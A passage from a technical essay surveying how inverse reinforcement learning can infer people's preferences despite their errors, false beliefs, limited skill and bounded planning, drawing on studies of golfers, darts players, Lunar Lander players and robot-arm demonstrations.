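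Which of these is true matters to anyone who wants to help her. Counting only green, fairway and pond, her rounds are worth 0.35 on average. If her shots over the water are errors, a caddie who always talked her out of them would raise that to 0.40. If they express passing tastes, her rounds are worth 0.46 once we count those tastes, and the same caddie would lower that to 0.40. The caddie can't tell which it is from her choices on this hole, because both accounts predict them equally well.

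Neither account explains why the golfer goes over nine times in ten. The economists' passing tastes are independent from one week to the next, and the entropy bonus rewards variety, but her actions vary little. Both methods therefore have to attribute her lasting tendency towards one action to the reward.

### What a wrong model costs

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors about the demonstrator the standard models can tolerate. One criterion is that, with unlimited data, the inferred reward must rank policies in the same order as the true reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they prove that under this criterion the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β but no other error about how the demonstrator chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the parallel result for the 2010 version of maximum causal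 entropy, which tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy term.

The golfer example shows why adjusting β is not enough. If she wants the green and knows her odds, no value of β makes her hit over more than half the time, because β controls how often she errs, not which way. An observer who fits β separately to each hypothesis would conclude that, under G, she chooses at random, and would still favour the pond by 40 to 1 after ten rounds. If we require only that the inferred reward have the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model works for more demonstrators, roughly any who sometimes take every action but take the best one most often. The golfer takes the worse shot most often, so the model fails for her even by this weaker standard.

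These results concern guarantees, and a method without a guarantee might still be only slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model of the person. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and the assumed probability of what the person does. They prove that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of data, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They construct this demonstrator by distorting the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, which seems fair.

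They also prove a reassuring bound. Write the reward as a list of parameters θ. If the policies are strongly log-concave in θ, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between person and model),

where c measures the strength of the log-concavity. Roughly, the condition means that raising a reward never makes an action that has been losing favour start to regain it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but many natural biases satisfy it.

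A bound of this kind helps when the model is nearly right. Suppose θ runs from 0, where our golfer wants only the green, to 1, where she wants only the pond. The squared error in her inferred θ then can't exceed 1. With β = 5 the bound is about 1.9, so it holds but doesn't rule out any possible error. For false beliefs about the environment, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence in terms of how wrong the belief is, but that bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². In a long task with γ = 0.99 the factor is 10,000, so even a slightly false belief makes the bound very loose.

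Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound alone. In grid worlds where a move went astray 30% of the time, they simulated people who underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about setting a spacecraft down on a pad, the unknown reward was the position of the pad. They collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. An observer who assumed these players were near-optimal would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gradually changed the observer's model from a near-optimal pilot towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell smoothly as the model improved. But they improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was supposed to describe, and an ordinary observer has no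 such method. They also assume that unlimited data from a correctly modelled person would identify a single reward, which sets aside a large part of the problem.

### Wrong about the options, wrong about time

An observer may understand how someone chooses but be wrong about which options she had to choose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packets and higher prices.

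In one set of simulations, people in four grid worlds with patches of lava each chose the best path from a limited set, while a robot inferring their preferences assumed a different set. The two sets could differ in five ways, each tested in 24 trials, and the robot's loss was measured against the results of a robot that knew the right set. The median loss was zero in all five cases, so most such errors did no harm, but the mean losses differed greatly. When the robot assumed people had extra paths, including one better than any they really had, the mean loss was 0.23. When it also overlooked some paths they did have, the mean loss was 2.06, and the loss in one trial reached 24.7.

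The worst trials happen when a person has only bad options and takes the least bad, while every alternative in the robot's model is better still. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, someone who dislikes both lava and long walks has to take a long path through lava. The robot's model includes shorter and cleaner paths, so the robot assumes that she rejected them and infers that she wants as much walking and as much lava as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options, since this makes the worst case rarer, and since assuming extra options even helped slightly on average when the person really could take the best one. This advice is doubtful for someone who lacks skill, because the best option is often something she can't do, and assuming that she can is the same mistake as assuming that the wheelchair user can climb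 the steps.

Misjudging what a person knows can lead to similar errors. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes he knew it was closed would conclude that he wanted a walk. Another person keeps forgetting her passwords, and a method that doesn't model forgetting might infer that she means to reset them.

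They also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward of unknown size that shrinks slightly the longer she takes. A rational person would work on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. After she has waited six days, an observer who assumes that she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she writes it, the observer's estimate of the reward rises back to about where it began, because the observer now attributes all nine days to noise and has learned almost nothing. An observer who allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

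Steinhardt and Evans explain why checking a model's predictions can fail to reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which he enjoys boring work predicts his behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that has the goal right but is slightly wrong about how he pursues it may do worse. Selecting models by predictive accuracy can therefore favour the one that has his preferences backwards.

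Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in agents whose true rewards they knew. An observer who treated these agents as Boltzmann-rational often inferred the rewards less accurately than one who ignored the behaviour and kept to the prior. For instance, a short-sighted agent in a small grid heads for a minor reward nearby because its planning never reaches the large one further off, and the observer concludes that the minor reward is nearly as good. Knowing the kind of irrationality often helped a great deal, even when the observer had the wrong degree. An observer who knew that an agent was short-sighted, but had the wrong formula for short-sightedness, still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice.

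### What a right model is worth

In the same experiments, irrational agents often revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones, provided the observer had the correct model of the agent. Every type of irrationality had this effect at some degree, except one based on prospect theory, in which people feel losses and gains unequally. The clearest example is a simulated driver joining a motorway, with four possible rewards. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four, so the observer can't rule any of them out. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if her reward puts enough weight on speed, and merges otherwise. Watching her reduces the uncertainty to the equivalent of about two candidate rewards.

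Similarly, a golfer who always chooses the best option but can clear the pond only one time in five goes around it whether the green is worth 1 or 0.6 to her, so her choices don't reveal which value is right. A Boltzmann golfer with β = 5 tries to clear the pond 27% of the time if the green is worth 1, and 20% if it is worth 0.6. Over enough rounds, an observer who knows β can infer how much she wants the green from how often she makes this mistake. Without β, the observer can't tell, because a more consistent golfer with β = 7, for whom the green is worth 1, also tries 20% of the time.

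Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis make the most direct claim about failure, that an observer can determine preferences accurately even when the demonstrator's policy is poor by those preferences. They extended Bayesian IRL with a prior over β as well as over rewards, and tested it on randomly generated decision problems and on mazes where a move succeeded 70% of the time, averaging over 100 runs. They then computed a policy for the inferred reward and scored it by the demonstrator's own reward. Policies from their simpler algorithm consistently scored higher than the demonstrator, even a nearly perfect one. Those from three earlier methods, including Ng and Russell's, did not outscore the demonstrator on average.

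This doesn't contradict the theorems on misspecification. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generated every demonstration with a Boltzmann policy and gave their algorithm a Boltzmann model and the true workings of the environment. They left it to estimate β, which Skalse and Abate show is the one thing about the demonstrator's choices that an observer can safely get wrong. Their demonstrators failed often, but in the way the algorithm's model assumed. The experiment also scores the machine's policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The result is good evidence that a machine can outdo the person it learns from, but weaker evidence that it has inferred her preferences correctly, since different rewards can lead to the same policy in one environment and different policies in another. Chan and colleagues' informative agents likewise depend on an observer with the right model. Chan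 and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both find that a better model of the person usually gives a better estimate of the reward, but neither group shows how to get such a model from the behaviour of someone whose reward is unknown.

More recent methods apply IRL at a much larger scale without changing this. In 2024 a team working on Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Methods published in 2025 learn directly from recorded behaviour and need no description of how the environment works. Rawat and Rust point out that such methods still implicitly assume that people's beliefs match the real odds, which is what we should doubt about the golfer. As of August 2026 they find relatively little work on whether poor behaviour comes from an inability to optimize or from irrational beliefs. One study they cite, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025) by Anderson,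 Rosen, Rust and Wong, traces professionals' poor choices of where to serve to false beliefs about what each serve achieves. The inference works because the researchers took it as given that a server wants to win the game, so they didn't have to infer the reward.

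## Can a method allow for clumsy hands and false ideas of one's own control?

The calculations about the golfer assumed that she knows how often she clears the pond. Suppose she believes that she reaches the green four times in five, but really does so one time in five. Her choice of shot depends on what she expects, so if she wants the green, hitting over the pond seems worth 0.8 to her and going around 0.4. With β = 5 in the Boltzmann model, she hits over 88% of the time. If she wants the pond, hitting over seems worth only 0.2, and she does it 27% of the time. The false belief swaps the two probabilities, so the same nine shots over and one around now favour her wanting the green by about 7,000 to 1.

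A golfer who wants the pond and knows her skill therefore makes the same choices as one who wants the green and overrates her skill. An observer can't tell them apart by watching any number of rounds on this hole, and has to rely on prior knowledge of golfers' beliefs. Suppose one golfer in ten overrates herself this much, one in a million aims for ponds, and the two traits are unrelated. After ten rounds, the odds that she wants the green are about 110,000 to 1, and further rounds hardly change them.

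### Learning a false belief from tasks with a known goal

A real method has to estimate what a person believes, rather than invent a figure such as one in ten. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a method in which the observer first watches the person do tasks whose goal is already known. Suppose the golf club holds a competition in which the green earns 1 point, the fairway 0.4 and the pond nothing, and our golfer cares only about points that day. Her choices are then evidence about what she believes. If she hits over the pond in nine rounds out of ten, her choices best fit a belief that she clears it 84% of the time. The observer can assume that she believes the same on ordinary days, and use that belief to infer what she wants from what she does.

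The general method fits an internal dynamics model T, which gives the probability of each next situation, as the person sees it, after each action. For every task the program also needs the values Q that someone with those beliefs would give to each action. These follow the same equation as in standard IRL, with T in place of the real odds, and better actions are again exponentially more likely. The program adjusts T and the Q values together to minimize

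−log P(observed actions) + (ρ/2) × (sum of squared errors in the equation for Q).

The first term favours Q values that explain what the person did. The second penalizes Q values that a person with belief T would not have arrived at, and the constant ρ sets the weight of that penalty. Each task has its own Q because each has its own goal, but all tasks share one T. T can't be learned by recording what followed each action, as an ordinary program for learning how a machine responds would do, because the events the person expected often didn't happen and so aren't in the record.

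The program needs data from more than one task. If the person always has the same target, the program can account for every action with the assumption that the person expected it to lead straight there. With several targets, this no longer works, because a button must have the same expected effect whichever target the person is after. Reddy and colleagues also tried another safeguard, limiting T to results that some real action could have produced, as if the person had merely mixed up the buttons.

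*Where Do You Think You're Going?* first tested its method on simulated people. One moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that "left" might take them down. The appendix reports that the program unscrambled the controls much more easily when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square, and that more training tasks helped. Another simulated person steered a point towards a target as if it had no inertia, and kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. This exaggerates a real error, since people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how a thrown object will move. The program correctly inferred that this simulated person believed the keys set the speed, when they actually set the acceleration.

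The simulation most relevant to preferences again used the grid with scrambled controls. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward when it assumed that the person understood the controls, but learned it accurately when it used the fitted beliefs. A variant of an earlier method that learned the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their own program could also, in principle, work without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

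### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then asked twelve people to play Lunar Lander, the game in which Hong and colleagues' players also misjudged gravity. The players had to land between two flags, placed in any of nine positions. Each person played 45 games without help and 45 with help from a program, which was useful partly because it didn't need to know where the flags were. When a player pressed a key, the program used the fitted beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

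The fitted beliefs corresponded to a slower game than the real one, with weaker forces. This matches how people played, since they seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a difference that could easily be chance. So people felt the helper did what they meant, even though it often overrode the keys they pressed.

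Nobody can check the fitted beliefs directly, and Reddy and colleagues take the success of the help as grounds for confidence in them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a player who knows how fast the craft falls but reacts late will also fire the engine too late, and will look like someone who thinks the game is slower. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably have helped players who react late whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard.

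The helper also wasn't fitted to the individual. The researchers varied which condition came first to avoid confusing the effect of help with the effect of practice, so some people needed help before they had played unaided. Each person therefore received help based on the earlier participants' games. When the researchers later fitted a model to each person's own games, it came out the same. The study therefore shows that one correction suited everyone, but leaves open whether the method can tell one person's misconceptions from another's. And since everybody was trying to land between the flags, the researchers tested whether the method can infer an unknown preference from mistakes only in simulations, not with real people.

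### Separating effort from unsteadiness

Noise in the muscles makes a person's movements less accurate and also changes what a sensible person tries to do. Larger muscle commands produce larger errors, so someone who knows this may make a smaller movement than the goal seems to require. Someone who finds movement tiring may do the same. An observer has to separate these two reasons to infer how much a person minds the effort.

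A simplified example shows how this can work. Someone reaches for a target at distance d and intends a movement of length u. Errors in the hand's movement have a typical size of k × u, and c is the price the person puts on effort. The expected cost is

(d − u)² + k²u² + cu²,

and the movement that minimizes it is

u = d / (1 + k² + c).

Suppose the target is 30 cm away, k is 0.2 and c is 0.16. The best movement is 25 cm, and repeated reaches scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 cm. From the average reach alone, an observer can infer only that k² + c = 0.2. An observer who ignores the muscle noise will attribute all of this to effort and overestimate c by a quarter. But the observer can use the scatter to calculate that k = 5/25 = 0.2, so k² is 0.04 and c is 0.16.

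This works because the observer knows where the target is. Someone who wanted to reach only 26 cm, and didn't mind effort at all, would also make 25 cm movements with the same scatter.

Inverse optimal control applies this reasoning to whole movements. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, model a person who sees their own hand imprecisely and corrects the movement as they make it. The person acts on an estimate of the hand's position, and the observer can't see that estimate. For each candidate set of costs, the program works out the best way to move, then follows the recorded movement step by step, estimating what the person believed at each moment. It chooses the costs that make the recorded movement most probable. It takes the noise levels as given, because researchers often know these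 fairly well and know much less about the costs.

In simulated reaching, the program had to infer three penalties, one for effort and two for still moving or accelerating when the hand arrived. Its typical error on a logarithmic scale was 0.027. A version without the noise that grows with effort had an error of 1.766. Giving that version constant noise of the right average size reduced the error to 0.702, but an observer of real movements wouldn't normally know that average. The only real data came from a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Movements simulated with the inferred penalties looked convincingly like the monkey's, but nobody had an independent measure of how much the monkey minded effort.

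Straub and Rothkopf (2022) make fewer assumptions in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*. They studied people who used a computer mouse to follow a blurred blob that moved randomly across a screen. Their fullest model infers how well a person sees the blob and the cursor, how variable their movements are, how much they mind effort, and how they think the blob moves. These factors affect tracking differently over time. For example, a person who minds effort lags behind the blob, while one who wrongly expects it to keep going in the same direction overshoots and has to turn back. In simulations, two minutes of tracking was enough to estimate how poorly someone saw the blob, with estimates ranging from about 20% below to 30% above the true value. Models that left out effort and variability in movement underestimated how well people saw.

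The real data allowed a partial check, because the three people studied had also done a standard vision test in which they said where a blob was. In the corrected results, a model that attributed all their tracking errors to eyesight estimated their visual uncertainty at 3.46 times the figure from that test, and the fullest model estimated it at 2.39 times. The original article gave 1.73 and 1.20. Straub and Rothkopf's *Correction* (2024) explains that their code had multiplied by the square root of two where it should have divided. The fullest model is still clearly better, but its estimate is no longer close to the vision test result.

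The gap was widest for the faintest blobs, where even the fullest model's estimate was 4.40 times the test's. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up following blobs they could still see. If so, the model mistook a lack of interest for poor eyesight, because it assumed that people were equally averse to effort at every contrast. A model that fixed eyesight and let effort vary could just as easily mistake poor eyesight for a lack of interest.

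Such mistakes could matter in medicine. *Study protocol TransTAM* (2024) describes the method as a way to measure unsteadiness, effort costs and beliefs in people with emotional disorders. It notes that physical effort feels more costly to patients with major depression than to healthy people. Somebody who tracks a target badly because effort feels costly needs different help from somebody who can't see the target. *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) presents this kind of inverse modelling of natural behaviour as a next step for vision research. Outside the laboratory, though, nobody assigns the person a target that the observer also knows.

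### Where should a poor darts player aim?

Darts shows how skill can change a person's aim while their preference stays the same. The highest-scoring part of the board is the treble 20, a small strip worth 60 points. Science Focus explains in *Where on the dartboard should useless players aim?* that it suits only players who rarely miss the 20 altogether, because the 5 and the 1 lie on either side. Tibshirani, Price and Taylor write in *A Statistician Plays Darts* that most players aim there whatever their skill, though this isn't always the best strategy.

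*Where to stand when playing darts?* (2020) works out the best aim for a dart that lands somewhere in a disc around the point of aim. A disc with a radius of up to 4 mm fits inside the treble 20, so the player scores 60 every time. As the disc grows, the best aim moves to the larger part of the 20 just above the treble. At a radius of 39 mm, the best aim jumps to the 19, towards the bottom of the board, and at 43 mm it jumps again, to a point near the treble 7. *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)* (2024) finds similar jumps when darts scatter more in one direction than the other, and calculates that a player can score up to 7.5 more points per turn by choosing the best aim than by always aiming at the treble 20.

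So two players who both want as many points as possible may aim at opposite ends of the board, and a slight improvement in skill can move one player's aim from the bottom to the top. An observer who ignores skill might conclude that the player had come to like the number 20. An observer who accounts for skill, but assumes that players know where they should aim, will misjudge the poor players who aim at the treble 20. Their aim alone doesn't show whether they overrate their accuracy, like the golfer, copy the professionals on television, or enjoy the occasional 60 more than its points justify.

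Measuring skill, in turn, requires knowing the aim. Tibshirani and colleagues offer players a personal map of the best places to aim, based on the scores of about 50 darts. *Play Like the Pros?* (2020) points out that their method treats the target of every throw as known. The method therefore has to attribute any scatter in the scores to an unsteady hand.

In a real match the target is less certain, even when it seems obvious. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (2023) gives the example of a player who has two darts left and needs a double 5 to win. He may deliberately aim a little towards the outer edge of the board. If he misses on that side he scores nothing and can try again, but if he misses on the inside he hits the single 5 and can't win with his last dart. His darts will land off-centre, as they would if he had a slight bias in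 his throw. An analyst's choice between deliberate aim and bias considerably affects how skilful the player appears in a model of the whole game.

### Comparing people only with what they could have done

The darts player can at least aim wherever he likes, but some people can't produce anything close to what they want. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Because the arm has many joints and the joystick is awkward, even her best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes she could have produced any movement will conclude that she wanted to spill it.

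The conclusion depends on the choice set, which is the set of movements the robot assumes she could have made. Suppose the robot uses the Boltzmann model with β = 5 to compare two rewards, one that rises from 0 to 1 as less coffee spills and another that does so as more spills. She shows it a movement that spills 75% of the coffee.

| Spills the robot thinks she could have shown | P(75% spill) if she wants none | P(75% spill) if she wants it all spilt | Odds after one demonstration |
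|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 12 to 1 for spilling |
| 75%, 100% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.5 to 1 against spilling |

After three such demonstrations, the full set gives odds of 1,800 to 1 in favor of spilling, while the restricted set gives odds of 43 to 1 against it.

The robot doesn't know the user's real choice set, and Jonnavittula and Losey show that waiting for her to reveal it takes too long. Someone with β = 5 who can tilt the cup or turn it over has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations, because she is trying to do the task well. The robot therefore has to guess, and Jonnavittula and Losey argue that it should assume too few options rather than too many. Suppose the person always chooses the best movement she can make. That movement is still the best in any smaller set that contains it, so a robot that leaves out some of her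 options never rules out her true reward. At worst, it considers only the movement she made and learns nothing. If the robot instead includes a movement she couldn't make, that movement may score higher than hers under her true reward, and the robot will then rule that reward out with complete confidence.

This is the opposite of the advice from Freedman and colleagues, who recommended assuming many options. Both groups are right about the cases they consider. The worst losses Freedman and colleagues found came when the robot overlooked some options the person had and added others the person didn't have, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey's proof covers a robot that only leaves options out. For someone who lacks skill, Jonnavittula and Losey's advice is safer, provided the robot can tell which movements the person is able to make.

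Their program constructs these movements from the demonstrations. It adds small random errors to what the user did, and it looks for similar movements that need fewer joystick commands or whose commands change less from moment to moment. If the user's own movement keeps the cup more upright than these do, the program infers that she wants it upright, and can then keep it more upright than she ever did.

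Ten students at Virginia Tech tested this with a seven-jointed robot arm and a joystick that moved in two directions. The researchers made all three tasks too hard to do properly. The students had to get rubbish round an obstacle into a bin without being able to rotate the arm's grip, stack a marker while the software added random errors, and carry coffee when every sideways movement also tilted the cup. They demonstrated each task three to five times. Bayesian IRL, which assumed they could have done anything, learned to repeat their faults. Comparing their movements only with randomly disturbed versions wasn't enough to show what they were trying to do. The full method estimated the true reward more accurately and produced nearly perfect movements, and the students rated it significantly higher than both alternatives.

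The difficulties in this study came from the equipment and were the same for everyone. A person's own limitations may not match what the program counts as a simple movement. Holding a joystick steady counts as simple, but someone with a tremor may find it impossible. If holding it steady would have spilt less coffee, the robot could again conclude that she likes spilling, even though she never had that option. The program can also mistake an intended spill for an accident. Someone who meant to tip a little coffee into a saucer will also have kept the cup more upright than the clumsier alternatives, and a reward that only rises as the cup gets straighter cannot represent what she wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey add that the program needs tuning, perhaps separately for each setting.

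### Learning what people want and what they can do together

A robot that works alongside someone for a while can estimate their ability directly. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, define capability as the chance that an attempted action succeeds. They separate it from the way the world responds:

P(next situation | action) = Σ P(next situation | outcome) × P(outcome | action),

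where the outcome is success or failure. The robot keeps a count of each. If it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and then sees a person succeed twice in nine attempts, it estimates her chance of success at 3/11, or 27%. At the same time it infers her goal from what she tries to do. It also models what she believes about the robot's abilities, and earns a reward for correcting her when she is wrong.

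Lee and colleagues tested this with 28 people, who each worked with a robot to fill five shopping lists. Only the person knew what was on the list. The person wasn't allowed to pick up bottles of cleaning fluid, and the robot couldn't pick up small sweets. Half the yellow cups had faults that people couldn't see, so a person picked a good one half the time, while the robot did so 80% of the time. If a robot assumes its partner can do anything and she never takes a bottle, it may conclude that there are no bottles on the list.

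Fourteen people worked with the new robot and fourteen with one that inferred the list but didn't model anyone's ability. The researchers left out four people who had failed a consistency check. Over the last three rounds the new robot's teams scored significantly higher (p = 0.002), and people said they trusted it more (p = 0.04). They didn't rate it significantly higher on understanding what they could do or on working out what they wanted, which are the two things it was built for. Unlike the other robot, the new one modelled the person's ability and also tried to teach them about its own, so the study can't show which of these improved the scores.

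People in this experiment could also signal to the robot that they wanted an item and couldn't pick it up. This is a sensible feature, but it gives the robot information that the other methods have to infer. The method also assumes that people know their own abilities. Applied to our golfer, it would estimate from her shots that she clears the pond about one time in five, assume that she knows this, and infer that she wants to hit the ball into the water.

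## Can a method allow for limited foresight and attention?

Lee Sedol lost because he sometimes failed to see what would follow from a move, not because his hand was unsteady. To infer what someone like him wants, an observer needs a model of how people's thinking falls short.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a person's preferences together with her beliefs and impatience. It models impatience as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means a more impatient person. Someone with k = 1 per day prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A "naive" planner doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a "sophisticated"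 one does and plans around them.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes into the shop. A simple preference for doughnuts poorly explains her walk, since another branch was closer to where she started, and a simple preference for the café doesn't explain it at all. The walk does make sense if she is a naive planner. Suppose k = 1, and a doughnut is worth 10 to her when she eats it and −6 one step later, when she regrets it. Lunch at the café is worth 2 at first and 10 one step later.

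| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Total without discounting | 4 | 12 |
| From the start (doughnut 4 steps away, café 6) | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.0 | 2/7 + 10/8 = 1.5 |
| From the doughnut shop's door (café 2 steps further) | 10 − 6/2 = 7.0 | 2/3 + 10/4 = 3.2 |

The nearer branch, three steps from the start, is worth 1.3 to her when she sets out, so she doesn't go there either.

The program reverses this reasoning. It computes how likely the observed walk is under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and planner type, then applies Bayes' rule. If Alice knows the neighbourhood, it infers that either she chooses very erratically, or she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop. If she liked the café much more, she would have walked on.

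In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three, and on the other goes to the café by a long route that avoids the doughnut shop. The program gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A method that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) judged that the person preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the program, but it does suggest that many people don't assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

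People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier trips on which the person had gone straight to the café, and they then rated temptation as the best explanation of walks like Alice's. Other people, who saw only a single walk, more often wrote that the walker hadn't known about the nearer branch or liked the second one better. Given only the single walk, the program also ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation, because temptation explains the walk only if the values of the two places fall within a narrow range.

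The walkers in these experiments were drawings, so nobody could check the inferences against what a real person wanted. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than other people's guesses. They also assume that the undiscounted total is what Alice really prefers, but she might disagree when she is standing at the shop door.

### Plans that stop too soon

Alice knew where each street led, but people often act before they have thought a plan through. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. In one of its test worlds, a simulated agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent examines possible future positions one at a time, favouring those that seem close to its gem.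 It stops after a random number of positions, 38 on average in the main tests, then follows the path to the last one it examined and plans again from there. If its estimate of distance ignores doors, going through the first door seems to bring it closer to the gem, so it may use its only key there and then be blocked by a second door.

The observer's program keeps many guesses, each pairing a gem with a partial plan for reaching it. It gives less weight to guesses that the agent's movements contradict, and extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every gem in advance.

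In one example, the agent uses its only key to unlock the first door on the way to the blue gem, without picking up two other keys that it needs. It can then never reach that gem. The program identified blue as the goal when the agent turned towards the door, and its answer stayed the same after the agent had used the key. Bayesian IRL, which assumes that the agent foresees everything and makes mistakes only in single moves, put most weight on the red gem. A third method, which assumes that every goal stays within reach, did not clearly favour any of the three gems. In a second example of the same kind, the program again correctly identified the blue gem and Bayesian IRL again chose the red. The third method chose yellow, the only gem the agent could still get.

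In these two examples, the new program inferred the true goal from a complete failure, but the larger tests provide little evidence about such cases. On imperfect routes through the maze, with three quarters of each route visible, the new program named the right gem 70% of the time, Bayesian IRL 75% and the third method 83%. Bayesian IRL had the advantage of being given, in advance, the positions the routes would visit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most of their test worlds don't allow an irreversible failure, so the averages can't show what their program does best. The program also named the right gem 79% of the time on routes made by five people, but the researchers recorded a route only once the person had reached the gem, so these routes probably included no complete failures.

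Some of the same researchers then compared a broader model with people's judgements in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The model allows three kinds of mistake: the agent may not plan far enough ahead, may carry out an action it didn't intend, or may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. The length of a mistake helps distinguish the first two. Someone who turns back for her keys one step out of the house may have moved without thinking, but someone who turns back at the bus stop more likely forgot to plan for them. If each step has a 5% chance of being a slip, the probability of ten slips in a row is about one in ten trillion, while a single short-sighted plan accounts for all ten steps.

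Eighteen people watched 16 journeys through the maze and judged which gem the agent wanted. In one journey, the agent again locked itself out. Both people and the full model identified the true goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, while the Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, which needed no key. Over all the journeys, the full model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

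Another 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks into a word. When it had stacked "paer", they judged that it wanted "pear", and the full model gave the same answer. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves than turning it into "pear". The overall correlation was 0.86. The Boltzmann model still did well on planning mistakes that the agent could undo in a move or two, so a simple model of error may be good enough for small mistakes.

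Alanqary and colleagues also asked people whether they had seen a mistake. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the word task, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. It seems people can work out what someone was trying to do without being able to say what went wrong. However, they chose from a short list of possible goals. An agent that only wanted to see what was behind the first door would have acted the same way, but neither the people nor the models could choose that goal.

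### Estimating how far someone thinks

An observer may not know how far ahead a person plans. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate both this limit and the person's rewards from behaviour. They argue that the Boltzmann model omits an important factor, because it bases the probability of a choice on its value but not on how hard it is to find. Their example is an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out, but not longer to walk, the agent goes to the blue one. The Boltzmann model can't explain the switch because the values haven't changed, but a limit on how far the agent searches can. An observer who knows the limit could also help the agent, perhaps with one hint at the start.

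For each possible limit on how much an agent thinks, the program predicts what the agent would do if it stopped there. It then averages these predictions, weighting each by how likely that limit is for the agent. Many planning procedures improve an answer step by step and can give their best answer so far whenever they stop. With such a procedure, one run up to the largest limit also provides the predictions for all the smaller ones, which is faster than a separate calculation for each.

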